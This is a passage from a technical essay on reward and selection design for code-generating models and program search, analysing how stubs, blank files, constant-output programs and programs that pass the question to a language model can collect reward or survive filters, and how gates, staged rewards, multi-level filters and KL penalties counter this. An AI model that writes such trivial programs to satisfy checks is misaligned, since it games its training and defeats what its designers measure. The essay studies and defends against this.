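$$R = G + 0.16\,B + 0.10\,E$$

where G is the share of the gap between a slow baseline and an expert's solution that the program closes, B is 1 if it beats the baseline, and E is 1 if it is at least as fast as the expert's. The maximum is 1.26.

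A stub that runs receives a reward of 0.10. The starting model, Qwen3-32B, solved only 11.1% of the test tasks, but most of its correct programs were fast. Based on the published averages, those correct programs alone contribute about 0.104 per attempt, so real attempts earn a slightly higher average reward than the stub from the start, unless many of the failures contain no program at all. Under SecureCodeRL's ladder, the same model's attempts would match a printing stub only if almost all its failed programs printed something.

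Most of this protection comes from the speed bonuses. A correct but slow program scores only 0.05 more than a stub, and a crash scores 0.05 less. If a generator could write only slow solutions, its attempts would outscore stubs on average only when correct programs were more common than crashes.

After training with the full reward, the model solved 54.6% of the test tasks. Removing the separate scores for failed programs lowered this to 39.5%, and removing either speed bonus lowered it to about 40%. A reward for correctness alone, which has none of these three parts, reached 50.0%. It is hard to explain why removing any one of three quite different parts lowered the result by 14 or 15 points when removing all of them lowered it by only 5. The researchers used a single seed, so differences between runs may account for much of this, and they say the results cannot show that each part is necessary.

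### Wrong answers that score less than silence

Unlike the other rows, the last row of the table gives the lowest reward to the program that gets furthest without being correct. *From Reasoning to Code* (Pennino, Raimondi and colleagues, 2026) used these values with GRPO to train models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to solve school mathematics problems in Prolog, a logic programming language. A right answer receives +1.0, a wrong answer −1.0, malformed code −0.5, and a program that times out or gives no output −0.1.

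If an answer has a chance x of being right, its average reward is x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1. This exceeds the −0.1 for not answering only when x is above 45%. Below 25%, even deliberate nonsense scores higher than an answer. Syntax errors raise the 45% threshold. If a fifth of attempts contain them, the remaining programs must be right more than half the time.

The researchers explain that they penalized syntax errors more than timeouts to encourage code that runs. That aim is sensible, but it does not require scoring a program that outputs nothing above one that outputs a wrong answer.

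Without an example in its prompt, the smallest model at first solved no problems, so giving no answer was its best option on every problem. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 63.7% of problems in at least one of four attempts. Its success rate per attempt must therefore have been between 16% and 64%, and it was certainly below 45% on many individual problems.

Pennino and colleagues do not report how many programs gave no output, so we can't tell whether this became more common during training. When the prompt included an example, the largest model's score fell from 81.4% to 67.2% during training and its answers became shorter. An increase in programs with no output could explain both changes, but so could shorter reasoning followed by wrong answers. The researchers blame the KL penalty, and scores rose when they removed it and also rewarded reasoning of a certain length. Those runs appear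 to have kept the same reward values for programs with no output. If so, those values were not enough on their own to cause a decline. The −0.1 may also not have been in use, because the paper's table of reward values omits it.

Counting the programs in the training logs that produce no output would settle the question. A designer can avoid the problem by giving empty output the same score as the worst wrong answer, so that answering is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of being right.

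### Gates against sums in experiments

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, a 2026 study led by researchers at Meta, has the best direct comparison of gates and sums. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B to write correct, fast programs, using several ways of combining correctness and speed into one reward and training for 10,000 steps with each.

They did this in two settings. In the first, a program counted as fast if it finished at least 90% of a selected set of speed tests within the time limit. In the second, it had to rank in the top 30% against human solutions, averaged over the speed tests. The table gives the percentage of programs that were correct and the percentage that were both correct and faster than at least half of the human solutions.

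| Reward | Correct (time limits) | Correct (ranking) | Correct and fast (time limits) | Correct and fast (ranking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict: correct and fast, or nothing | 46.9 | 46.2 | 29.2 | 31.3 |
| Gate: speed counts only if correct | 45.7 | 47.6 | 26.1 | 29.8 |
| Sum of correctness and speed | 39.1 | 35.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
| Correctness and speed as separate tasks | 38.0 | 30.3 | 22.7 | 21.8 |
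| Speed only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the same tests and a reward for correctness alone, the figures were 46.9% and 20.6%. The summed reward therefore made the model's programs faster but lowered correctness by 8 to 11 points. The two gated rewards increased speed more, with almost no loss of correctness. The researchers' explanation is that a sum rewards programs that are fast but wrong.

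The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In a separate part of the study, the researchers trained nine models with nearly the same reward, and the share of correct programs ranged only from 45.0% to 46.9%. The small differences between the two gated rewards, however, could easily be noise.

In a recent case, rewarding speed alone left a model with 7 billion parameters unable to solve any problem, probably because a program that exits immediately is as fast as a program can be. By contrast, RLPF's runtime-only run solved 37.9% of its tasks, presumably because only correct programs could receive a reward for their runtime.

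The single verdict worked surprisingly well, given that a correct but slow program earns no more reward than one that crashes. But verdicts like this weaken the training signal. Early in training, 40% to 50% of the groups had identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them. The researchers compensated by sampling more programs per problem and using larger batches.

Grading correct programs more finely by speed did not help. When they received between 0 and 1 according to their exact speed ranking, the share of programs that were both correct and fast fell from 29.8% to 24.3%. The researchers suspect that small timing errors affected the reward and that a simple threshold filtered them out. They also tried giving every correct program at least 0.5 and using only the rest of the range for speed. The share fell further, to 21.4%, and correctness did not improve.

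*Beyond Inference-Time Search* (Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger difference between a strict gate and a lenient one. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write programs that select items from a catalogue for the highest total value. Some items exclude each other, and others require a second item. With the strict gate, a selection earned reward for its value only if it broke no rules. With the lenient gate, each violation subtracted a fixed amount from the score, so a valuable selection that broke one rule could score more than a modest one that broke none. Over three seeds, the share of selections that obeyed every rule averaged 97.8% with the strict gate and 57.4% with the lenient one.

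A strict gate works only if some programs pass it. Here, 86% of the 64-sample groups that the researchers examined contained at least one valid selection. But their recipe is fragile in other ways. Changing how they scaled a selection's value cut the share of valid selections to 70.4%, with large differences between seeds. The same fragility may explain part of the lenient gate's poor result.

### What GRPO does with a sum

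The weight condition compares average rewards. GRPO compares programs within a group, so a criterion's influence can differ a lot from its weight. If program i scores r_ik on criterion k, its advantage under a sum is

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,(r_{ik} - \bar r_k)}{\sigma}$$

where r̄_k is the group's average on that criterion and σ is the standard deviation of the total rewards.

If every program in the group meets a criterion, then r_ik equals r̄_k for all of them and the criterion has no effect, however large its weight. In the Prolog study, an answer could earn up to 1.625 points for using the right tags and only 1.0 for being correct, but once all the answers have the right tags, only correctness separates them. The format points matter again if any answer gets the tags wrong. Easy criteria therefore have the most influence early in training, when attempts are most likely to fail.

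Criteria can also cancel each other out. Suppose a reward gives 0.5 for a clean report from a static checker and 0.5 for passing the tests. A correct program with an untidy import scores 0.5, and so does a tidy program that does nothing. If a group contains only these two kinds of program, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing, although half the programs may be correct. Giving the tests more than half the weight makes the correct programs score higher.

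Dividing by σ also cancels the effect of a small weight in any group where no program earns more than that weight, as in the earlier example of the lone compiling program. Even a safe weight such as w = 0.1 therefore protects only the groups that contain a correct program. With eight programs per group, about one group in six has no correct program at a success rate of 20%, and about two in three have none at 5%.

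Without the division, the expected update follows the average reward, so the weight condition applies as derived. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* omitted the division from GRPO because it would have given too much influence to groups in which a single timing error caused the only difference in reward.

Another option is to normalise each criterion separately before adding them up:

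$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{ik} - \bar r_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here σ_k is the group's standard deviation on criterion k alone. When all the programs score the same on a criterion, it contributes zero. The table compares the two formulas for w = 0.1.

| Group of eight | Program | Advantage with one normalisation | Advantage with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stub, seven crashes | Stub | 2.65 | 0.26 |
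| One correct, one stub, six crashes | Stub | −0.11 | −0.17 |
| One correct, one stub, six crashes | Correct program | 2.63 | 2.55 |

In the first group, separate normalisation restores the intended weight, so the stub gets only a tenth of the advantage that a lone correct program would get. That advantage is still positive, so separate normalisation slows the drift towards stubs but doesn't stop it. It also doesn't correct a weight that is too large. With w = 0.5, the stub in the second group has a positive advantage under both formulas (0.90 and 0.68).

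Separate normalisation also has a drawback with graded scores. If seven programs have a similarity score of 0.50 and one has 0.51, dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns that difference into an advantage of 2.65 times the criterion's weight. Separate normalisation therefore suits pass-or-fail criteria better. Rescaling all the criteria to the same range, such as 0 to 1, before adding them is a different method. It prevents one criterion from dominating merely because of its units, but σ still depends on the total.

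### Changing the reward during training

A designer can change the reward during a run, for example by starting with easy checks and adding harder ones later, or by starting with a bonus and gradually removing it.

Ouyang and colleagues compared adding rewards together from the start with introducing them in stages. In the staged runs, the model moved to the next reward once its recent average on the current reward reached a threshold of 0.5 or 0.8. The table shows the share of HumanEval problems that DiffuCoder, the most easily disturbed of their models, solved after each run. Before training, that share was 0.652.

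| Rewards | Added together | Staged, threshold 0.5 | Staged, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and tests | 0.476 | not tried | not tried |
| Format, syntax and tests | 0.488 | 0.585 | 0.616 |
| Format, syntax, static check and tests | 0.573 | 0.634 | 0.646 |

Staging helped in every comparison that used the same set of rewards. The largest gain on HumanEval, from 0.488 to 0.616, amounts to 21 of the 164 problems, but even the best staged run scored slightly below the untrained model. On LiveCodeBench, which has newer and harder problems, the same run scored 0.138, compared with 0.134 before training and 0.065 for the run that added the four rewards together.

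The choice between staged and summed rewards mattered much less for Qwen2.5-Coder. The staged runs scored between 0.884 and 0.902 on HumanEval, and the matching summed runs scored 0.872 and 0.884. All of these scores were below the model's score with the test reward alone.

DiffuCoder's score rose with each easy check added to the sum, reaching 0.585 when the sum also included similarity to a reference. The weight condition therefore doesn't seem to explain the poor results from summed rewards. If giving format as much weight as the tests had caused them, adding more easy checks should have made them worse. Since the test reward alone also lowered DiffuCoder's score, training this model on tests may do damage that the other rewards partly offset.

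Staging may also have succeeded for reasons unrelated to the order of the rewards. A model that never reaches a threshold continues training on the earlier reward. The static check alone improved DiffuCoder's score, so a run that spent most of its time at that stage would score well regardless of the order. Records of when each run changed stage would show whether this happened.

Staging is risky in the first stage, when the model trains on a single easy criterion and a stub can earn the full reward. The threshold limits the damage by ending the stage before the model fully optimises that criterion. A designer can reduce the risk further by running null programs against each stage's reward, because a final reward that rejects them does not protect the earlier stages.

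Massoudi and colleagues instead reduced a bonus during training. Their reward weights the answer's format at 0.1, a set of checks on the code at 0.2 and the value of the selection at 0.7. One check gives a bonus of 0.2 if the code contains any word from a list that includes "graph", "neighbor" and "interactions". This bonus stays at full size for the first 40% of training, then drops to a fifth of that size.

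A program could earn this bonus just by including a comment with the word "graph", which is a good reason not to keep the bonus permanently. After weighting, it was worth only 0.04 at the start and 0.008 later, out of a total of about 1. The researchers did not compare the fading bonus with a constant one, so the effect of fading it is unknown. When they removed all the structural checks, the share of valid selections dropped to 74.8%, with wide variation between seeds. They attribute the drop mainly to losing a different check, which penalized programs that sort items by weight and ignore how the items interact.

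Fading a bonus can stop it from distorting the finished model, but it does little to prevent early collapse. The highest safe weight depends on p and q, which normally rise as the generator improves. In the summing example, this limit is 7% at the start, but it would be 83% if the generator improved until its programs ran without an error 90% of the time and were correct 50% of the time. A fading bonus has its largest weight at the start, when the limit is lowest, so the generator may already write little except stubs by the time the bonus fades. The starting weight must therefore be below the limit for the untrained generator.

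## Filtering programs through several levels of selection

A designer who retrains a generator on its own programs, or picks one of several samples for a user, only needs to decide which programs to keep and does not need a score for every one. A single easy filter has the same weakness as a single easy reward, but applying several different filters in turn can remove nearly all the trivial programs. Each filter is a *selection level* and works like a gate in a reward. The designer keeps only the programs that pass every level.

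### An example with 1,000 candidates

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 candidate programs. 100 are trivial (such as blank files, stubs and constants), and the other 900 are genuine attempts. Half of the genuine attempts crash.

| Level | Trivial programs left | Honest attempts left | Trivial share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Runs without an error | 100 | 450 | 18% |
| Output changes with the input | 5 | 430 | 1% |
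| Passes the tests | 0 or 1 | 150 | Under 1% |

A level that passes a share t of the trivial programs and a share h of the honest ones multiplies the ratio of trivial to honest programs by t/h. All the trivial programs run without an error but only half of the honest ones do, so the error check doubles the ratio. The next level keeps only programs whose output changes with the input. It passes 5% of the trivial programs and 96% of the remaining honest ones, so it divides the ratio by about 19.

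If the designer stopped after the error check, the next generator would train on a set in which 18% of the programs are trivial. At the same pass rates, each round of selection would increase that share, bringing it to 47% after three rounds.

The order of these levels affects how many runs filtering takes but not which programs survive, since each program passes or fails each level regardless of the others. Suppose the error check takes one run per program, the comparison of outputs takes one more, and the tests take another 20. In the order shown, filtering takes 1,000 + 550 + 435 × 20 = 10,250 runs, compared with 20,000 for running the tests on every candidate. If the tests are weak, the earlier levels also remove constants that would have passed.

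### Programs that hand the task to someone else

Trivial programs can look quite different when a program is allowed to call a language model. Zhou, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised Analogical Learning using Language Models*, trained Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on its own filtered programs. The programs answer questions such as whether a person was absent from an event. A good program asks a language model when and where the event took place and where the person was at the time, then compares the two locations. A degenerate one passes on the whole question:

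```python
def answer(person, event):
    return ask_llm(f"Was {person} absent from {event}?", bool)
```

The researchers had no correct answers to filter with, so they made their own. For each original question, the model wrote 20 similar ones and answered each of them ten times. The researchers kept a question if at least nine answers agreed, and used the majority answer as its label. They then applied these filters to the programs:

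1. **Accuracy.** A program must give the right label on enough of the similar questions. For the strictest use, this means at least three quarters of them and never fewer than three.
2. **Similarity to the question.** They drop a program if one of its queries is almost a paraphrase of the original question.
3. **Number of queries.** They drop a program that queries the language model only once.
4. **Unused parameters.** They drop a program that ignores any of its inputs.
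5. **Repeated errors.** They drop a program that produces an error on more than two of the similar questions.

The accuracy filter is unlikely to reject the program above, because the labels come from a closely related model that answered the same questions consistently. The next two filters do reject it. A program that always returns the same answer can also pass the accuracy filter by luck, as it can pass a small test suite, but the filter for unused parameters removes it because it ignores its inputs.

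Zhou and colleagues measured how much their models relied on programs that pass the question on by discarding those programs at test time. On a set of yes-or-no questions, this lowered accuracy by 11 points for a model trained only on the initial examples, but by only 3 points for the model trained on the filtered programs. This suggests that the filters worked, but the second model also had more training data, and the researchers did not remove the filters one at a time.

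A program can still pass all five by rewording the question and adding an irrelevant query. The rule about the number of queries also drops correct programs for questions that depend on a single fact.

### Filters inside an evolutionary search

Evolutionary search filters its programs in every generation, so a shortcut that passes once can spread through the population. Semmelrock, Strizzolo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve and Optimize by Evolving Code*, built a checker called CheckMate for this setting. A language model rewrites earlier programs to solve industrial problems, such as scheduling metal-cutting jobs on machines. CheckMate then takes each training instance of the problem and follows these steps:

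1. It runs the program, and counts a crash or a timeout as a failure.
2. It parses the output to make sure that it is complete and in the right format.
3. It gives the output to a verifier, which checks it against a formal statement of the problem's rules.
4. It records the result and scores the program's running time, memory use and, where relevant, the quality of its solution.

The search starts from an empty program, which fails because it produces nothing to verify. Its speed does not raise its score, because the final score combines correctness and efficiency using functions such as the product and the harmonic mean, which are zero when correctness is zero.

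A less obvious shortcut is to declare that an instance has no solution. The training set includes only solvable instances, so this answer always counts as a failure.

Strict verification may reject every program at first, so the researchers recommend including easy instances. For their hardest problem, they added five very easy ones to make a training set of 25.

CheckMate also stops evaluating a program after three failures in a row and counts the remaining instances as failures. This saves time, but it makes the score depend on the order of the instances. Eight of the 25 instances in that training set were easy. A program that could solve only those would score 8 if they came first, but 0 if three hard instances came first.

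The search ran four times for each of three problems. On two of them, all four final programs solved every test instance, while leading general-purpose solvers solved 28% and 61% within ten minutes per instance. On the third, the final programs solved between 82% and 89%, compared with 65% for the solver. Programs could still fail on the third problem because CheckMate verifies individual outputs, not the program itself. Semmelrock and colleagues have not yet tested which of CheckMate's components matter.

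### Choosing among samples with imperfect tests

A system that writes several programs and returns one of them needs a way to choose. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, compared several selection methods on 301 tasks for programmable logic controllers, the computers that run industrial machinery. A controller works in repeated *scans*, reading its inputs, running its program and updating its outputs in each one. Eight language models wrote the programs, and a program counted as correct if its outputs matched those of a reference program after every scan.

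| Method | Correct programs | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| One program, no selection | 74.6% | 1,929 |
| First of five that the compiler's front end accepts | 79.9% | 9,740 |
| Best of five on generated tests | 81.0% | 16,015 |
| First of five accepted, after repair | 81.7% | 11,922 |
| Best of five on generated tests, after repair | 83.3% | 18,197 |

The front end is the part of the compiler that checks a program's syntax and types and translates it. In the repair step, a model gets one chance to fix a program that the front end rejected.

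More than half of the total gain came from the weakest filter, compilation, because about 88% of the single programs that compiled for these models were already correct. In Sijwali and Saha's experiments with DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, only about 17% of the valid programs passed all the tests, so the same filter would have left mostly wrong programs.

Choosing programs by generated tests added 1.1 points without repair and 1.6 points with it. With repair, it corrected the result for 49 of the 2,408 task-model pairs but replaced a correct program with a wrong one for 10. Repair without the generated tests added slightly more, 1.8 points, and used about a third as many extra tokens.

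Errors in the tests help explain the small gain. The same model wrote the tests and the programs, though it wrote the tests first and did not see them while writing the programs. In a pilot with 24 tasks, the researchers ran 138 usable test suites on the reference programs. The expected outputs were right for 83.9% of the scans, but only 75 of the suites (54%) had no errors. A correct program would fail at least one test in each of the others.

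Chen and colleagues ranked the candidate programs by whether they ran to completion, then by the number of tests passed, then by the number of wrong outputs. Keeping only programs that passed every test would have discarded many correct ones. A filter should reject a program outright only if its results are reliable; otherwise, ranking is safer.

The generated tests can be trivial too. To be accepted, a suite had to contain at least two complete test cases and give every input at least two different values, which excluded suites whose inputs never change.

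Generating more candidates did not help beyond a point. Increasing the number from five to eight raised the share of tasks with a correct program in the pool from 86.4% to 87.6%, but the system returned four fewer correct programs and used 39% more tokens. Extra candidates make it more likely that the pool contains a correct program, but also that a wrong one does well on faulty tests.

### How small programs take over a population

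Genetic programming is evolutionary search over programs, usually represented as trees of operations. The programs tend to grow without getting better, a problem known as *bloat*. Large programs are slow to evaluate and may generalise poorly, so many researchers select for small size as well as accuracy. But if small size is weighted too heavily, the population can fill with tiny, useless programs.

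Badran and Rockett (2010), in *The Influence of Mutation on Population Dynamics in Multiobjective Genetic Programming*, studied how this happens in a search that minimised both a program's error and the number of nodes in its tree. One program *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. The search ranked programs by dominance and selected mainly those near the top.

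A single-node tree, such as a program that just returns one of its inputs, is the smallest possible program. No larger program, however accurate, can dominate it, so the search keeps ranking some single-node trees at the top.

One of their tasks, 6-parity, shows how strong this pressure can be. A program gets six true-or-false inputs and must work out whether the number of true ones is odd or even. If it ignores any input, flipping that input changes the correct answer but not the program's answer, so the program is right on exactly 32 of the 64 possible combinations. A single-node tree is also right on 32, so it dominates every larger program that ignores an input. Selection therefore removes partial solutions that the search needs to build on, such as a program that correctly computes the parity of the other five inputs.

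Crossover, which swaps parts of two parent programs, produces the single-node trees. If it swaps one whole parent for an end node of the other, one child has only one node. Two single-node parents can produce only single-node children. With crossover alone, the population collapsed to single-node trees in every run, and in one setup it did so within about 10 generations.

De Jong, Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Reducing Bloat and Promoting Diversity using Multi-Objective Methods*, added diversity as an objective to reward programs that differ from the rest of the population. They solved 3-, 4- and 5-parity efficiently, with what they believe are the smallest possible programs. De Jong and Pollack later concluded that selecting for size as a separate objective works when the search also maintains diversity.

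Badran and Rockett point out that the earlier experiments had introduced diversity and mutation at the same time. When they added only mutation, which replaces part of each child with a new random tree, the population no longer collapsed. Mutation offsets the pressure towards small programs by continually adding material. A single-node child has only one node to replace, so it immediately becomes a larger tree. This is good evidence that a separate diversity objective is not necessary to prevent collapse, at least when mutation follows every crossover. Diversity may still help the search find better programs.

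### Using size only as a tie-breaker

Another remedy is to consider size only after accuracy. *Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure* (Luke and Panait, 2002) describes a method that selects the smaller of two programs only if their fitness is equal. In two experiments, the method reduced program size and maintained good fitness. However, Badran and Rockett note that size has almost no influence when few programs have equal fitness.

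When the first criterion is weak, breaking ties in favor of shorter programs leads to collapse faster than having no size rule. For example, if fitness is "runs without an error", every working program ties, and the tie-breaker always chooses the blank file because it is the shortest.

Rosin (2019), in *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs*, avoids rewarding incorrect programs for being small by giving a size bonus only to programs that are correct on every training example. All other programs get one point for each correct number in their output, whatever their size.

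### Selecting on one test at a time

The usual way to compare programs in genetic programming is to add up their errors on all the tests. This favours a program that is mediocre everywhere over one that solves some cases perfectly and fails badly on others. *Lexicase selection* keeps the tests separate. Helmuth, Spector and Matheson (2014), in *Solving Uncompromising Problems with Lexicase Selection*, describe how it chooses each parent:

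1. Start with the whole population and put the tests in random order.
2. Keep only the programs with the lowest error on the next test.
3. Repeat until one program is left. If the tests run out first, choose at random among the remaining programs.

Here is how it would choose among three programs for the summing task. The correct answers to the three tests are 6, 9 and −3.

| Program | Error on `1 2 3` | Error on `4 5` | Error on `2 -5` | Total error | Chance of selection |
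|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result always one too high | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Ignores minus signs | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1/2 |
| `print(6)` | 0 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 1/6 |

Selection by total error would always choose the program whose answers are one too high. Half the time, lexicase selection chooses the program that ignores minus signs, because it is exactly right on two of the three tests. The only feature that program lacks is handling minus signs.

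Helmuth and colleagues tested lexicase on four problems in which a program must pass every test to count as a solution. They report that it was much better at finding solutions than methods that combine all the test results into one number. It also kept the population more diverse, which may partly explain the improvement. Lexicase's worst-case running time grows with the square of the population size, but in practice it often eliminates most programs after a few tests.

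Lexicase does not exclude trivial programs. In the example, it selects `print(6)` when `1 2 3` comes first and `2 -5` second. A designer can prevent this by first removing programs whose output never changes.

Some systems apply lexicase selection to different qualities instead of tests. *MGPO* (2026), a method for training models that design proteins, applies it to the separate components of a reward and to novelty. For programs, this is risky with any quality on which a trivial program does best. Checking that a program runs without an error is fairly harmless, because a blank file only ties with the other working programs and the next test can eliminate it. Size is dangerous, because if a designer added small size as an eleventh criterion to ten tests, the blank file would win whenever size came first, which is 9% of the time.

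Size is safer as a final tie-breaker here too. *Lexi2* (de Lima, Carvalho and colleagues, 2022) combined lexicase selection with a preference for smaller programs. Programs became significantly smaller on all four test problems, while fitness improved on two and did not decline on the others.

### What the extra levels cost

Each level leaves fewer programs to learn from. In the example with 1,000 candidates, only about 150 remain. Zhou and colleagues started with 7,800 questions and ended with about 11,300 training examples, roughly two and a half times their initial set. They list this small amount of data as a limitation and attribute it to their filters.

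The programs that pass the filter are also mostly solutions to easy tasks. Suppose there are 500 candidates for easy tasks, of which 30% pass, and 500 for hard tasks, of which 1% pass. The filter keeps 150 easy solutions and 5 hard ones, so the share of programs that are for hard tasks falls from 50% to 3%. Limiting the number of programs kept per task reduces this imbalance.

Making tasks easier to solve can let more candidates pass a filter without loosening it. Working with school mathematics, Zhou and colleagues kept a question only if ten programs gave the same answer. Initially, 25% of the questions qualified. The share rose to 44% when the model first solved some intermediate steps and added the results to the question.

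A strict filter also discards programs that are almost correct. The summing program that never prints its result fails any check on output, although one added line would fix it. The repair step in the controller experiments fixes programs like this before the filter discards them. CheckMate sends error messages and violated rules back to the language model to use in later attempts.

Partial credit can also preserve near misses, but it rewards special cases. Rosin found that a simple search that accepted every small improvement tended to accumulate rules of the form "if the input is X, output Y", which do not generalise. His method instead tries many variants before accepting the best one, so small gains from such rules are less likely to direct the search.

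*SEPO* (2026), which evolves prompts instead of programs, protects specialists. It first drops any new prompt that does not beat its parent on a few examples. It then keeps any remaining prompt that solves an example no stored prompt solves, has a higher total score than its parent, or is shorter. A blank prompt is unlikely to be kept for being short, because it would first have to beat its parent.

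The most serious cost is false confidence when several levels have the same blind spot. If three levels each let through 10% of wrong programs and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% get past all three. If they all miss the same programs, 10% do. There is good evidence that such overlap is common:

- **Agreement between programs.** In the first round of the mathematics experiment, about 9% of the answers on which all ten programs agreed were wrong.
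- **Tests by the same model.** In 15 of the controller cases, a correct program tied with the wrong one that the system returned. In 13 of them, the two programs gave identical outputs on every generated test, so even perfect expected answers could not have separated them.
- **Outputs that nobody checks.** Of 157 wrong controller programs, 98 had the right outputs by the final scan. Any number of tests that looked only at the final scan of the same runs would have missed them.

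Adding more levels of the same kind does little about this. Levels are more likely to catch each other's mistakes if they use different evidence, such as tests written by a person, a separate formal check of the output, or a comparison of intermediate results.

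## Keeping the generator close to its starting model

The remedies so far change what the criterion accepts. A KL penalty instead acts on the generator, lowering its training score as its output moves away from the reference model's. Most models rarely write blank files before this training, so the penalty gives some protection even against degenerate programs the designer never thought to test for. How much it protects depends on which of the reference model's programs pass the criterion and how close training comes to its theoretical optimum.

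### The best policy under a penalty

Let a(x) be the probability that the reference model writes program x, π(x) the probability that the trained policy writes it, and r(x) its reward. With a penalty of weight β, training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{a(x)}$$

To find the maximum, multiply each program's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescale the results so that they sum to one:

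$$p_\beta(x) = \frac{a(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β[log p_β(x) + log Z − log a(x)]. Substituting this into the first formula cancels a(x) and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_\beta)$$

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore p_β. Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the formula as a Bayesian update in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence and the best policy is the posterior.

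With a pass-or-fail reward, exp(r/β) is e^{1/β} for every passing program and 1 for every failing one. If the reference model passes with probability A, the probability of each passing program grows by the same factor:

$$\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{1 - A + A\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

As β approaches zero, this factor approaches 1/A and the probability of failing programs approaches zero. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this limit the *filtered model*, which is the reference model restricted to passing programs in their original proportions. Without a penalty, the reward does not favour the filtered model over one that always writes the same blank file, since both always pass.

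Suppose 2% of the reference model's programs are trivial and always pass, and the other 98% are honest attempts that pass half the time. The passing programs make up 2% + 49% = 51% of the total, so the trivial share of the filtered model's programs is 2/51, or about 4%. If the honest programs keep failing at the same rate, as in the earlier example of shrinking programs, repeated selection without a penalty doubles the ratio of trivial to honest programs in every round. The trivial share reaches 40% after five rounds and 95% after ten.

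The table repeats the calculation for other pass rates, always starting with 2% trivial programs.

| Honest programs that pass | Trivial share of the filtered model | Trivial share after five rounds of selection |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 3% |
| 50% | 4% | 40% |
| 10% | 17% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 67% | Over 99% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

The last two rows show the method's main limit. If the reference model's only passing programs are trivial, the best policy under a small penalty writes only trivial programs. A large penalty can prevent this only by keeping the pass rate low. In the last row, β would have to be about 0.6 to keep trivial programs to 10% of the output, and the other 90% would still fail.

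Dymetman suggests choosing a target pass rate m instead of choosing β directly. The matching weight is

$$\beta = \frac{1}{\log\frac{m}{1-m} + \log\frac{1-A}{A}}$$

For a target pass rate of 90%, β is 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes 50% of the time. A designer can estimate the reference model's pass rate, A, by running the check on a batch of its samples.

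Teams often use much smaller weights, such as the 0.01 in Ouyang and colleagues' experiments. At that weight e^{1/β} is about 10^43, so the best policy passes almost every time even if the reference model passes only once in a million attempts. In theory, such a small penalty hardly limits the pass rate and mainly determines which passing programs the model writes.

### Why training falls short of the optimum

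The formula assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that training finds the best one. Dymetman argues that both assumptions fail in practice. A language model can easily learn to write one particular program, since it only has to make each next token of that program very likely. The filtered model is much harder to learn because, at every token, the policy would have to account for how likely each continuation is to end in a program that passes.

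A small penalty cannot offset even a modest difference in pass rate. In the example with 2% trivial programs, suppose the network can learn either of two policies. The first writes only trivial programs and always passes. Its divergence from the reference model is log(1/0.02), or 3.91. The second writes mostly nontrivial programs, passes 90% of the time and has a divergence of only 0.35.

| Penalty weight β | Score of the trivial policy | Score of the mostly honest policy |
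|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.86 |

The honest policy scores higher only if β is above about 0.028. GRPO divides the reward by its standard deviation, which raises this threshold because it at least doubles a pass-or-fail reward and leaves the penalty unchanged.

Dymetman demonstrates the effect with a toy model that writes sequences of three tokens, using a vocabulary of three. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, but the model chooses each token based only on the one before it. With β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. With β = 0.1, it put 97% on one of them. The filtered model gives almost half of its probability to the six other passing sequences. Real language models can use all the earlier tokens in a program, so they do not have this limitation. Dymetman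 presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

Some evidence of the same effect comes from a full-sized model. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language with an automatic proof checker. GRPO without a penalty greatly improved the model's first attempts but made its proofs less varied. With 16 or more attempts per problem, the starting model solved more problems than the trained one. On one problem that the researchers examined closely, the trained model wrote the same proof 16 times. A penalty with a weight of 0.1 preserved more variety but improved first attempts less.

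Here the model converged on correct proofs because the checker rejects anything else. With a weaker criterion, it could end up repeating a stub instead.

### Training towards the filtered model directly

Korbak and colleagues used KL-Adaptive Distributional Policy Gradients (KL-DPG), which targets the filtered model without using a penalty. This method raised their model's compile rate while only slightly shortening its functions.

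1. **Define the target.** The target is p(x) = a(x)r(x)/Z, where r(x) is 1 if program x compiles and 0 if it does not. Z is the original model's compile rate, which was 0.56.
2. **Make two copies of the original model.** One is the policy π, which training updates. The other is a sampling model q, which writes the programs.
3. **Update the policy.** For each program x that q writes, change the policy's parameters θ by

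$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\frac{a(x)\,r(x)}{q(x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)$$

where α is the learning rate. This makes a compiling program more probable and ignores a failing one.

4. **Replace the sampling model only if the policy is better.** After each round, estimate KL(p‖π) and KL(p‖q). If the policy is closer to the target, copy it into q. Otherwise keep the old q.

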